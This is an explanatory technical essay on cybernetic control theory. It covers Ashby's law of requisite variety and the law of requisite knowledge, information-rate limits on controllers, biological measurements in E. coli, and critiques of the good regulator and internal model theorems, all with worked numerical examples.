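The first machine turns each box back by exactly as much as it is off, so every box ends at 0 and no uncertainty remains. The last two machines do equally badly because both leave the boxes in four equally common positions. One chooses at random among all four of its options and the other uses only one, so the extra options don't help here without knowledge of which to choose.

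The second machine has a sensor that can only distinguish boxes that are 0 or 1 quarter turns off from boxes that are 2 or 3 off. The machine does nothing to the first group and turns the second group back by two quarter turns. Half the boxes come out straight and the other half are one quarter turn off, which leaves 1 bit.

The third machine makes the right turn 70% of the time and each of the three wrong turns 10% of the time. H(R|D) is therefore 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits. Subtracting this from the 2 bits of H(R) gives a mutual information of 0.64 bits, less than a third of what perfect control requires.

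The machine with the pair sensor scores higher even though it gets fewer boxes right, because bits measure how far the disturbance narrows down the response, and the success rate is only part of that. The third machine's errors can leave a box off by one, two or three quarter turns, while the second machine's errors always leave it off by one. If the third machine's errors were all in the same direction and by the same amount, it would still be right 70% of the time, but its mutual information would be 1.12 bits and only 0.88 bits of uncertainty would remain in the outcome.

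Which machine is better depends on the consequences of a mistake. A customer who rejects every crooked box should prefer the machine that is right 70% of the time. A factory with a second station further down the belt might prefer the pair sensor, because the second station would only have to check whether a box is crooked and, if so, give it one fixed turn. A report of a controller's mutual information should therefore include its success rate.

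### When the outcome is worse than the minimum

The formula gives the minimum entropy of the outcome, and a controller can do worse. Suppose the machine with the pair sensor chooses at random, with equal probability, between the two turns that might be right. Half the boxes still come out straight, but the crooked ones are now off by a quarter turn in either direction, so the entropy of the outcome rises from 1 bit to 1.5. The machine now uses twice as many responses without having gained any information.

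The loss can be calculated if the table fixes the outcome of each pairing and no outcome repeats within a column. In that case, H(E) = H(D) − I(R;D) + I(R;E). The last term is the information that the outcome carries about the response, and it measures the variety that the controller itself adds to the outcome. H(E) reaches the minimum only when this term is zero. With the coin toss it is half a bit, because a box left a quarter turn clockwise shows that the machine made the smaller of the two possible turns.

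The room with a heater and a cooler but no thermometer has the same problem. With everything unplugged, its three equally likely temperatures have an entropy of 1.58 bits, but moving the switch at random raises this to 2.20 bits, spread over five possible temperatures. The box machine avoids this problem only because boxes already come out in all four positions when it does nothing, so random turning can't add variety. Touchette and Lloyd prove that, for controllers without information, mixing actions at random never removes more entropy than the best single action does.

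A controller can also have the wrong information. Suppose the boxes carry the same label on the front and the back, so a half turn makes no difference. Positions 0 and 2 now count as the same outcome, as do 1 and 3, and K is 1 bit. The machine with the pair sensor has 1 bit of mutual information, so the formula allows a minimum of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. But the sensor can't distinguish a box that is 0 off from one that is 1 off, which is the only distinction that still matters. Half the boxes come out sideways, and 1 bit remains. The formula doesn't account for this because it includes all information about the disturbance, whether or not it is relevant to the outcome. A sensor that detected only whether a box was sideways would also supply 1 bit, and the machine could use it to get every box right.

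Entropy is also an average, which makes it a poor guide to rare disasters. If a controller handles every disturbance perfectly except one that occurs once in a thousand times and always leads to the same bad outcome, H(E) is only about 0.01 bits. That is a near-perfect score, even if the outcome destroys the plant. Girolami and colleagues add that the entropy version assumes a process that repeats many times, and that Ashby's original count of possibilities should be used for one-off cases. For rare and serious disturbances, checking the row in the outcome table is safer.

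### Estimating it from records

To measure a real controller, an analyst needs a log of each disturbance and the controller's response. Suppose the log of the box machine covers 400 boxes, 100 from each starting position. For the machine that is right 70% of the time, each row of a table of disturbances against responses will contain about 70 correct turns and about 10 of each wrong turn. Dividing each count by 400 gives the probabilities needed to calculate I(R;D).

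Short logs make a controller look better informed than it is, because chance patterns look like dependence. In a log of 40 boxes, a machine that turns at random will seem to have roughly 0.2 bits of information on average. With 400 boxes, that average falls to about 0.02 bits.

The log also has to record the real disturbance, measured independently of the controller's sensor. If a machine faithfully follows the readings of a broken sensor, H(R|D) calculated from those readings is zero, so its responses look completely determined. But the mutual information between its responses and the real positions of the boxes may be zero. Heylighen and Joslyn define the mapping over perceived disturbances, so a careless reader could easily measure those instead of the real ones.

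A controller can score low because it lacks a sensor or because it lacks a rule for choosing a response. The trainee with the working panel and the operator with the dead one can both score zero. An analyst can distinguish the two cases by also measuring how much the controller's readings depend on the disturbance. If the readings carry 2 bits of information about the disturbance and the responses carry none, the controller is receiving the information but not using it.

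### The law of requisite constraint

Joslyn describes much the same requirement in his law of requisite constraint, where he treats a controller's ability to avoid wrong choices as a constraint on its behaviour.

His page gives no formula, but the encyclopedia article he wrote with Heylighen defines constraint as the maximum variety minus the actual variety. Its example is a berry that is either small and green or large and red. If size and colour varied independently, the berry would have 2 bits of variety. Because each determines the other, it has only 1 bit, so the constraint is 1 bit. Anyone who sees that a berry is small can predict that it is green.

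The same calculation works for a controller. The box machine has sixteen possible pairings of position and turn, or 4 bits. A machine that sees the exact position uses only the four correct pairings, or 2 bits. The constraint is the difference, 2 bits, which equals the machine's mutual information. The two match because I(R;D) is always H(D) + H(R) minus the joint entropy of D and R. Measured this way, requisite constraint and requisite knowledge are the same requirement.

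Joslyn concludes that a workable controller needs an intermediate amount of variety. This is good advice about the variety a controller uses, but it is less convincing about the variety available to it. The machine with the pair sensor can make four different turns and does best by using two of them. The other two do no harm until it starts choosing them at random. Spare options are a disadvantage mainly while a controller is still learning its mapping, because they increase the number of mappings it might try. Joslyn cites the intermediate entropy of linguistic texts and chromosomes as support, but these are sequences of symbols rather than choices made in response to disturbances, so they are weak evidence about how many options a controller should have.

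### Who contributed what

As the derivation shows, Ashby's 1956 entropy proof already contains the H(R|D) term that Heylighen and Joslyn credit to Aulin. Ashby also notes that the minimum outcome entropy is lowest when this term is zero, "i.e. when R is a determinate function of D".

A reader could miss this because of a misprint. In the 1999 electronic edition of Ashby's book, the last line of the proof has the conditional entropy of E where it should have that of R, and the line before it also has a wrong symbol. The earlier lines and the sentence after the proof make his meaning clear. In the next section he adds K, but he gives the result only for the case where the disturbance determines the response. He therefore never wrote all the terms in one line, though a single substitution combines them.

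Aulin-Ahmavaara's 1979 work on hierarchies of controllers produced a law, quoted in Joslyn's *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (1993), that the need for hierarchy grows with the "average uncertainty of available regulators". That phrase probably refers to H(R|D) or something close to it, and Heylighen and Joslyn may well have taken the term H(R|D) from Aulin-Ahmavaara. But Ashby had already published it in 1956, and Girolami and colleagues credit the inequality to him.

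Heylighen's 1992 statement of the law of requisite knowledge uses only words. The later version by Heylighen and Joslyn includes a formula, but its new content is mostly interpretation. Ashby treated H(R|D) as a term that is zero in the best case, while they treat it as the controller's ignorance, which comes in degrees and which learning can reduce.

Heylighen argues that a controller knows enough to choose better than blindly only because earlier blind trials took place and genes or memory retained the successes. On this view, the water animal's working rules are the ones left after natural selection eliminated the 24 fatal mappings. Ashby's inequality measures how much such a rule achieves, but it does not explain how a controller acquires one.

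## Checking that enough information reaches the controller in time

A controller with enough options and a good rule for choosing among them still needs information about each disturbance. That information travels over a link, such as a nerve, a cable or a weekly report, and every link has a channel capacity, the greatest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Ashby concluded that the capacity of a regulator, R, to regulate "cannot exceed R's capacity as a channel of communication".

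This follows from the formula H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(R;D) − K. A response can depend on a disturbance only through the information that travels from one to the other, so I(R;D) cannot exceed the capacity of that path. If disturbances bring 5 bits per second and the path carries 3, at least 2 bits per second will reach the outcome unless buffering absorbs them.

Buffering reduces the information a controller needs. In one of Ashby's exercises, a source produces 5 bits of disturbance per second, but the outcome varies by only 2 bits per second when the controller does nothing. The controller therefore needs at least 2 bits per second about the disturbance, rather than 5. If someone also steers the outcome by sending the controller orders at 20 bits per second, the link from the controller to the system must carry at least 22 bits per second.

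### Shannon's theorem on correcting noise

Ashby noticed that his limit matches the tenth theorem in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Suppose a telegraph line carries 1,000 bits per second and randomly corrupts one in a hundred. An observer who can see both ends sends corrections to the receiver over a separate link. Marking every bit "right" or "wrong" would take 1,000 bits per second, but because errors are rare, a good code can reduce this to about 81. Under Shannon's theorem, a link with less capacity than that cannot remove all the errors.

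In the comparison, the noise corresponds to the disturbance and the correction link to the controller. The telegraph line has to deliver a varied message, whereas the controller's outcome should stay constant, which is equivalent to a message with zero entropy.

The match is incomplete. Shannon also proved that a correction link with enough capacity can remove all but a tiny fraction of the errors. Ashby's law doesn't guarantee this kind of success, since a well-informed controller may still have no response that works. Shannon's guarantee also relies on codes that spread the corrections over long blocks of digits, so the receiver has to wait for each block to finish. A link can therefore be less useful than its capacity suggests to a controller that has to act quickly, such as a driver in a skid.

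### The general and the ten divisions

In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect has an optic nerve of 100 fibres, each carrying 20 bits per second, and faces ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in any second. The nerve can carry 2,000 bits per second, and identifying which dangers are present takes at most 10, so the nerve's capacity does not limit the insect's defence.

Another exercise estimates the disturbances a ship faces from the capacity of its controls. The telegraph to the engine room can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds, and the wheel can take one of fifty positions every second, so together they can carry about 6.3 bits per second. Since the crew can normally control the ship with these, the disturbances from gusts, traffic and shoals normally amount to no more than that. The estimate leaves out disturbances that the ship's weight and hull shape damp.

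The best-known exercise concerns a general facing an army of ten divisions. Each division can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits per day, which makes ten million in all. The general's intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters per minute for 8 hours at 2 bits per letter:

10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits per day

That is less than 6% of what the enemy can do. The general can also dictate orders at 500 bits per minute for 12 hours a day, or 360,000 bits per day. Even with perfect intelligence, the general could respond to less than 4% of the enemy's variety.

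Because information has to pass through both links, the narrower one sets the limit. At least 9.64 million bits per day go unanswered if nothing buffers them. Doubling the number of signallers would not lower this figure, because the general still couldn't dictate any faster. A better code wouldn't be enough either, because with 26 letters it could carry at most 4.7 bits per letter, which would raise the intelligence to about 1.35 million bits per day without increasing the flow of orders.

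The exercise is about whether the general can achieve complete regulation, which is a very high standard. Most of what ten divisions do in a day makes no difference to who wins. If only one bit in fifty matters, the general needs 200,000 bits per day, and both links can carry that many. But someone then has to pick out the important facts before the signallers send them, and a scout who doesn't know what the general needs may pick the wrong ones.

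Ashby sorted everyday shortages by whether they restrict the information a controller receives, as deafness and a rain-covered windscreen do, or the actions it can take, as a lost arm and a jammed rudder do. A railway signalman in fog knows all about the disturbance, which is the fog itself, but has trouble finding out where the trains are. He therefore lacks information about the state of the system he has to control.

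### Acting before the disturbance strikes or after

In Ashby's game, the controller responds after the disturbance appears but before the outcome occurs. Engineers call this feedforward control. For example, a mouse has this kind of control if it sees a cat and reaches its hole before the cat catches it. Ashby describes the mouse as reacting to the threat rather than to the disaster.

By contrast, if someone lowers a cold flask into a water bath, the thermostat gets no information about it until the water starts to cool. This is feedback, in which the controller learns about a disturbance from its effect on the outcome. The body regulates its oxygen supply in the same way. At high altitude, it makes more red blood cells only after a lack of oxygen triggers the increase.

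Conant calls the two kinds of controller cause-controlled and error-controlled. He showed in 1969 that cause-controlled regulators avoid some of the limitations of error-controlled ones, and that their channel capacity is important to how well they can regulate.

Feedforward requires information to travel faster than the harm, so speeding up communication often helps. Ashby's examples include the myelin sheaths that make nerves conduct faster, and the sense of smell, which lets an animal prepare before it meets another animal. Merchants sent cables instead of messengers so that a port could prepare for a ship with a perishable cargo.

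An advantage of feedback is that the designer doesn't need to list the disturbances in advance. The thermometer in the bath responds to the temperature change caused by a cold flask, a patch of sunlight or an open door. A feedforward bath would need a way to detect each of these, and it wouldn't correct for any disturbance its designer forgot. Many controllers therefore use feedforward for the disturbances they can detect early and feedback for the rest.

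### Why a controller that sees only errors can't be perfect

Ashby argued that a controller that relies entirely on errors can never regulate perfectly. He left out the formal proof, which is short. It starts with a table in which no outcome repeats within a column, and assumes that the response depends only on the outcome.

1. Suppose two different disturbances end in the same outcome.
2. The controller then gives the same response to both, because the outcome is all it can see.
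3. One column of the table would therefore contain the same outcome twice, which contradicts the condition on the table.
4. So every disturbance leads to a different outcome, and the controller has blocked nothing.

In Ashby's informal version of the argument, the controller gets its information about the disturbances through the outcome. The steadier it holds the outcome, the less information the outcome carries about the disturbances, and if the outcome never varied, it would carry none.

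Thermostats work anyway because harm usually comes in degrees. Ashby gives the example of a land animal, which can become slightly dehydrated long before it dies of thirst. A controller can respond to a small error and prevent a large one, so this kind of control is extremely useful even though it is imperfect.

Error-controlled regulation also depends on disturbances that last or follow a pattern. Conant describes error-controlled regulators as coding devices that take advantage of constraints in the sequence of inputs. Suppose the machine on the conveyor belt from the previous section can't see a box until it has already turned it. If the boxes arrive in batches of 100 that all face the same way, the machine can learn from the first box of each batch and turn the other 99 correctly. But if every box arrives in a random position, seeing one box doesn't help the machine turn the next, and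 only a quarter of the boxes will come out straight however carefully it inspects them.

The batches also show a limit to Ashby's argument. His proof covers a controller whose response depends only on the present outcome, but this machine can store the right turn once it has found it and keep using it after the errors stop. A controller with memory can hold the error at zero for as long as the disturbance stays the same. If the disturbance changes, the controller can detect the change only after a new error occurs.

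### How much feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd's bound, which the previous section introduced, puts a number on what observation is worth. Let ΔH_open be the largest reduction in entropy that the controller can achieve without observing the system, whatever the system's starting distribution. Let X be the system's state and C the controller's. Then:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Touchette and Lloyd observe in their longer paper that once a feedback controller has taken a reading, it behaves like a controller without sensors that starts with a better estimate. The proof is easiest to follow with this in mind.

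1. The reading lowers the average uncertainty about the state from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C).
2. For any given reading, the controller's action can remove at most a further ΔH_open.
3. The final uncertainty is therefore at least H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH_open, even for someone who knows which action the controller took. For anyone else it can only be the same or higher.

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that this result applies to a single action and that later work extended the analysis to more general measures of cost. For a series of actions, *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that only new information reduces the entropy. Measurements that are correlated with earlier ones add less information than independent ones. A manager who reads three reports drawn from the same spreadsheet receives little more information than one report contains,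 although the reports use three times the capacity.

Some systems also generate uncertainty by themselves. Touchette and Lloyd use the logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x) at each step. For many values of r the map is chaotic, and any small range of starting values spreads out by an average factor of 2^λ per step. If the controller can only make small changes to r, and every setting it can choose is chaotic, it needs at least as many bits per step as the smallest λ among those settings. Without that information, it can't keep x near a target.

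### The data-rate theorem

Engineers have worked out the same requirement in detail for linear systems. Suppose a chemical reactor should stay at a fixed temperature. Without correction, any deviation quadruples every minute, and new disturbances add or remove up to 1 degree per minute. A sensor measures the deviation exactly but can send the controller only one of M messages each minute.

Suppose the controller knows that the deviation lies within C degrees of zero. The M messages can divide that range into M equal parts. From the message it receives, the controller learns which part contains the deviation and can aim its correction at the middle of that part. The remaining deviation is at most C/M. Over the next minute this grows to at most 4C/M, and the new disturbance can add 1 degree, so the deviation then lies within 4C/M + 1 degrees of zero. If M is 4, this limit grows by a degree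 every minute. If M is more than 4, it settles at 1/(1 − 4/M) degrees.

| Messages | Bits per minute | Largest deviation in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | grows without limit |
| 5 | 2.32 | 5 degrees |
| 8 | 3 | 2 degrees |
| 16 | 4 | 1.33 degrees |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1 degree |

To control a state that multiplies by a at each step, the controller needs more than log₂|a| bits per step, or more than 2 bits when a = 4. Extra bits reduce the deviation but cannot bring it below 1 degree, because information about each disturbance reaches the controller only after the disturbance has occurred.

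Kostina, Peres and colleagues proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) how many messages are needed when disturbances have no fixed maximum size. If the number of messages is the same at every step, the minimum is the whole-number part of a, plus one, so a = 4 again requires five. If the number can vary from step to step, any average above log₂ a bits is enough, under mild conditions on the disturbances.

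Unlimited disturbances require a more elaborate scheme, because one will eventually push the state outside any range the messages cover. Kostina and colleagues' scheme uses one bit per step when a is below 2. The sensor normally reports whether the deviation is positive or negative. Every so often, it instead reports whether the deviation is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops acting and the sensor tests larger and larger ranges until one contains the state. The scheme also works with a constant delay and with a link that loses a small fraction of its messages.

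When a linear system has several parts that grow at different rates, their information requirements add up. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general requirement as the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues, the factors by which the growing parts multiply at each step. If three parts multiply by 4, 2 and 0.5 per step, the system needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step. The third part adds nothing to the total because it shrinks without control, much like a disturbance that buffering absorbs.

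This simple form applies to linear systems and error-free links. The same paper explains that for nonlinear systems, keeping the state near a point and keeping it within a region are different problems that may need different rates. The theorem also assumes that the controller knows how the system behaves. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies the rates needed when the controller knows the system's parameters only roughly. Practical designs often use more than the minimum rate, but *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) notes that engineers can make the gap as small as they like by fitting the messages to the system's structure.

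### Measurements in living cells

The bacterium that Heylighen and Joslyn describe on Principia Cybernetica Web has only two actions, so each choice can use at most 1 bit. Biophysicists have since measured how much information one such bacterium, *E. coli*, gathers. It swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractive chemical rises, the cell tends to run for longer before it tumbles, which gradually carries it towards the source.

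In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) first used a model of this movement to derive the maximum speed at which a cell could climb a gradient at a given information rate. The maximum speed rises with the square root of the information rate, so doubling the speed takes four times the rate.

They then estimated the actual rate from three sets of measurements. They tracked swimming cells to find out what concentration changes a cell encounters. They held 442 cells in place, raised and lowered the concentration of an attractant by 10%, ten times in each direction, and recorded the response of an enzyme that passes the signal on towards the cell's motors. They also recorded how much the enzyme's activity fluctuated in 262 cells at a constant concentration.

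The information rate was 0.22 bits per second multiplied by the square of the gradient's steepness, with steepness measured per millimetre. In the gradients the team tested, this comes to between about 0.002 and 0.035 bits per second. To know before each tumble whether conditions were improving, a cell would need about 1 bit per second. The cells still climbed at about 66% of the highest speed possible with the information they had.

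Information therefore limits this controller much more than its options do. It can work with so little information because a wrong choice wastes about a second of swimming before it can try again.

The random arrival of molecules at a cell's surface limits how accurately the cell can sense its surroundings. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that the bacteria do not come close to this limit. The physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell, who proposed the limit in 1977, had argued that they do. The team repeated the measurements in three background concentrations of aspartate, an amino acid that attracts the cells. In shallow gradients, the enzyme's activity captured at most about 1.4% of the relevant information in the arriving molecules. In steeper gradients the share rose to about 10%, because even a poor sensor can detect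 a strong signal. Most of the loss occurred inside the controller, because of noise in the cell's own signalling.

*Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) calls the work compelling but notes that it relies mainly on information theory rather than on independent simulations of the cell's chemistry. It also suggests that the cells may not need more information. In simulations, an ideal cell that used all the information available at its surface climbed the gradient only a few times faster than a real one. That fits the square-root relationship, under which a hundredfold increase in information raises the maximum speed only tenfold.

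Controlling the number of molecules inside a cell is even harder. A cell can use feedback to keep a protein at a steady level, but the signals are themselves molecules that the cell makes and destroys at random times. Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson (2010) proved that the smallest possible standard deviation in the protein's level falls only with the fourth root of the number of signalling events. Halving the fluctuations therefore takes 16 times as many events, and reducing them to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) cites this dependence as an example of what information theory can reveal about control.

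Measurements of proteins are consistent with such a limit but don't establish it. *Origin and Consequences of the Relationship between Protein Mean and Variance* found no genes whose protein levels varied significantly less than the usual relationship between mean and variance predicts. The paper suggests that the drawbacks of suppressing the noise may outweigh the benefits, or that cells may have evolved networks that tolerate it. Kong and Liu (2026) also show, in *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, that feedback can't suppress a network's internal noise indefinitely without making the network less sensitive to outside signals or slower to respond.

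### How a shortage shows itself

A link with too little capacity often causes delay. The general's signallers would need more than seventeen days to report one day of enemy manoeuvres in full. Even if the reports were accurate, the general would be responding to positions the enemy had left long before.

Delay can in turn cause oscillation. Suppose the water in a shower is 4 degrees too hot and stays at whatever temperature the tap gives it. Once a minute, the person in the shower corrects the tap by the error they have just felt. If the water takes time to travel through the pipe, that error is out of date. This table shows how far the water coming out of the tap is from the right temperature:

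| Correction | Start | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | 5 min | 6 min | 7 min | 8 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, no delay | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full, 1 minute late | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Full, 2 minutes late | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −8 | −4 | 4 |
| Half, 1 minute late | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

With a delay of one minute, the temperature swings forever, although nothing has disturbed it since the start, and with two minutes the swings get bigger. Every reading was correct when the water left the tap but out of date when the person felt it. The last row shows that the size of the correction also matters, so oscillation alone doesn't prove that information is arriving late. If a person felt the error at once but always corrected it by twice the right amount, the water would also swing between too hot and too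 cold.

A log with accurate times can help distinguish these cases. If the responses depend strongly on the disturbance an hour ago and only weakly on the current one, the information is late. In a fast-changing environment, late information can leave the controller doing no better than guessing.

A narrow link can also make different disturbances look the same to the controller, which then gives them the same response even when they need different ones. An analyst who sees a response work against one disturbance but regularly fail against another should first check the outcome table for a response that would have worked against the second. If there is none, the controller lacks an option. Otherwise, comparing the controller's readings in the two cases will show whether the difference was lost on the way. If it was, the controller needs a better sensor or a wider link.

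## Checking that the controller's knowledge is correct

Suppose the room, equipment and weather are the same as in the first thermostat example, with a heater, a cooler and a working thermometer, but the installer has swapped two wires. The thermostat now cools the room when it is cold and heats it when it is hot. The disturbance still completely determines the thermostat's response, so H(R|D) is zero, which Principia Cybernetica Web counts as complete knowledge.

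| | Correct wiring | Reversed wiring | Unplugged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold draught | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Strong sun | 20 | 28 | 24 |
| Quiet day | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| H(R\|D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I(R;D) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| H(E) | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Average error | 0 degrees | 5.3 degrees | 2.7 degrees |

The formula H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(R;D) − K gives the correct and the reversed thermostat the same minimum outcome entropy, 0 bits, but only the correct one reaches it. The reversed thermostat leaves as much entropy in the outcome as having no thermostat, and it makes the errors twice as large. The larger errors don't raise the entropy because entropy depends only on how often each temperature occurs, not on how far it is from 20.

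The law of requisite knowledge does require correctness when Heylighen and Joslyn state it in words, but their formula leaves that condition out.

Low outcome entropy doesn't prove that the knowledge is correct either. Suppose the machine that straightens boxes arriving 0, 1, 2 or 3 quarter turns off has a sensor that sits a quarter turn out of line. The machine turns every box back one quarter turn too few, so every box leaves the belt crooked in the same way. H(R|D) is 0, I(R;D) is 2 bits and H(E) is 0, which are all perfect scores even though no box is straight. There are 24 ways to pair the four positions one-to-one with the four turns, and all of them give an I(R;D) of 2 bits. Four of them hold the outcome constant, but only one of those leaves every box straight, and nine of the 24 leave no box straight.

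A controller that is consistently wrong is still easier to repair than one that guesses. Someone can swap the two wires back or turn the sensor by 90 degrees, and the controller will then work perfectly without receiving any more information than before.

### The good regulator theorem

Heylighen and Joslyn say their law is equivalent to the good regulator theorem and can also be called the "law of regulatory models". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, a dictionary entry credited to Krippendorff, calls the theorem a stronger version of requisite variety. On that reading, a controller needs enough variety and must also be, or have, a simplified copy of the system that preserves its structure.

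Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, asked whether a designer has to model a system to control it. For example, someone planning a controller for airport traffic usually begins with a model of the flow of aircraft, and may worry that a sponsor will call the model a waste of time. Conant and Ashby argued that the designer must model the system, and that a brain that keeps its owner alive successfully and efficiently must also model its surroundings.

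Their proof concerns the system's state, S, which means everything outside the controller that affects the outcome. At the airport, S includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks. The proof makes four assumptions:

1. The state and the response together completely determine the outcome.
2. Each state has a fixed probability.
3. A list of probabilities, one for each response in each state, fully describes the controller.
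4. Success means the lowest possible outcome entropy.

Conant and Ashby considered defining success as keeping the outcome within a set of good events, or as keeping a numerical error small. They chose entropy instead because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

The proof itself is short.

1. Take a controller that achieves the lowest possible entropy. Suppose that in one particular state it sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome *a* and sometimes one that leads to outcome *b*.
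2. Shift a little probability towards whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall. The outcome probabilities become more unequal, and this always lowers the entropy.
3. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so the supposition is false. In any one state, all the responses that the controller uses must lead to the same outcome.
4. If it uses several such responses in one state, it can drop all but one without changing the outcome. It then gives exactly one response in each state.

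Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest controller that minimises outcome entropy responds deterministically to the system's state. They call such a controller a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

This is much less than the title suggests. First, it doesn't cover every good regulator. For example, a machine might straighten boxes that have the same label on the front and back. If it detects a sideways box and tosses a coin to choose between the two turns that would straighten it, it never fails, but it doesn't always give the same response in the same state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such controllers and call them unnecessarily complex.

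Second, the mapping can discard almost everything about the system. The paper's abstract calls the controller isomorphic with the system, which would normally mean that their parts match one for one, but the proof lets any number of states share a response. Before choosing their definition, Conant and Ashby looked at examples ranging from a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map that shows only the connections accurately. They found no natural boundary between models and other things, and conceded that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim of this kind true.

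The theorem and the law of requisite knowledge overlap, but they aren't equivalent. The law limits what any controller can achieve with the information it has, whereas the theorem describes only the best possible controllers. Having a model also doesn't guarantee good regulation. The thermostat with swapped wires gives exactly one response in each state, which makes it a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, but it regulates badly. And if a single response works in every state, the simplest best controller uses no information at all, yet it still counts as a model under the theorem. The two principles agree when no outcome repeats within a column of the outcome table and the controller holds the outcome constant, because each disturbance then needs a different response.

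### Objections to the theorem

The proof lets the response depend directly on the system's state. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth (2021) objects that this assumes the controller already knows that state perfectly. Real air traffic controllers have to work out where the aircraft are from radar and radio, and most people would call that modelling. Under Conant and Ashby's definition, a device that merely copied the state to its output could be a model.

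Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping may assign the same action to every state. They don't regard a deterministic response as meaningful evidence of a model.

Another objection is to defining success by entropy. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. If the cleaning department makes an effort and gets the streets clean on half of all days, the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. If it does nothing, the streets are full of rubbish every day and the entropy is 0, so the theorem would count the idle department as the better regulator.

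Another participant replied that entropy can still serve if the analyst chooses a suitable variable. The analyst attaches coin tosses to bad outcomes, so that worse outcomes carry more uncertainty. If a day of rubbish comes with three coin tosses, doing nothing yields 3 bits. Making an effort yields 1 bit for the state of the streets plus an average of 1.5 bits for the tosses, or 2.5 bits in total, so it is now the better choice. But with only one toss per day of rubbish, doing nothing yields 1 bit and making an effort yields 1.5, so doing nothing has the lower entropy again. A third participant worked out the adjustment that the scores need to avoid this. The participant who proposed the coin tosses agreed that Conant and Ashby's own proof doesn't work with them.

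In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) consider the premises of the good regulator theorem highly unlikely to hold in practice. Researchers have relaxed some of these premises. For example, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows the outcome to be partly random even when the state and the response are fixed.

The critics are right that the paper's title claims too much. The paper supports only the narrower result that a controller gains nothing by choosing at random if it observes the system's state and is meant to keep the outcome as steady as possible. Touchette and Lloyd proved something similar for controllers with no information. Neither result shows that an airport designer must build a model first.

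### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in the mid-1970s. It applies to controllers that remove an error completely in the long run. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes it as the rigorous counterpart to Conant and Ashby's theorem.

For example, suppose a steady draught lowers a room's temperature by 4 degrees, and each unit of heating raises it by 1 degree. If a simple controller sets the heater to three times the error, meaning the number of degrees below the target, the room settles at 1 degree too cold. An error of 1 produces 3 units of heating, which leaves 1 of the 4 degrees uncorrected. Setting the heater to seven times the error reduces the shortfall to half a degree. No multiple can reduce it to zero, because zero error would switch the heater off.

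A different controller, which engineers call an integrator, adds half the current error to the heater's setting every minute. Starting from zero, the setting rises to 2, 3, 3.5 and on towards 4, while the error shrinks from 4 degrees to 2, 1, 0.5 and eventually almost nothing. Once the error is gone, the integrator's value stays constant, just as a steady draught does. In this sense the controller contains a copy of whatever generates the disturbance.

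The controller needs a copy of the disturbance's pattern because an error of zero carries no information, so the controller has to generate the cancelling signal itself to keep the error there. An integrator can do this for a constant disturbance because it stores the value needed to cancel it, so Ashby's argument against error-controlled regulators doesn't apply. If the disturbance follows a daily cycle, a stored constant isn't enough, and the controller needs an internal oscillation with the same period.

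"Model" here means a working copy of the source of the disturbances, not of the room. The strict form of the principle applies to linear systems whose properties don't change over time. It assumes that the disturbances belong to a specified class, such as constants or waves of a given frequency, and that the controller must still work when the room differs slightly from the designer's plan. Nonlinear systems need further conditions, and the guarantees often hold only near a particular operating point. An ordinary on-off thermostat has no integrator, and the room temperature moves up and down around the target. The principle requires an internal model only for perfect regulation, which this thermostat never achieves.

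### Theorems that ask for more than a mapping

Wentworth repaired the good regulator theorem by changing the problem so that the controller receives some information and has to decide what to remember before it finds out what it will have to do. A night-shift nurse writing a handover note is in this position. If the day shift only ever had to decide whether to give a patient a certain drug, the note could be a single "yes" or "no". But if the day shift may face many different decisions, the note has to cover anything that could affect any of them.

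Wentworth proved that such a memory must amount to a model if the controller makes the best possible decisions, the information arrives in at least two stages, the controller stores as little of it as it can, and the later tasks are varied enough. The tasks are varied enough if, whenever two sets of early observations imply different probabilities for the system's state, at least one possible task calls for different decisions. The shortest sufficient memory then encodes exactly those probabilities. This is close to the everyday meaning of a model, but few real controllers are optimal or store only the minimum.

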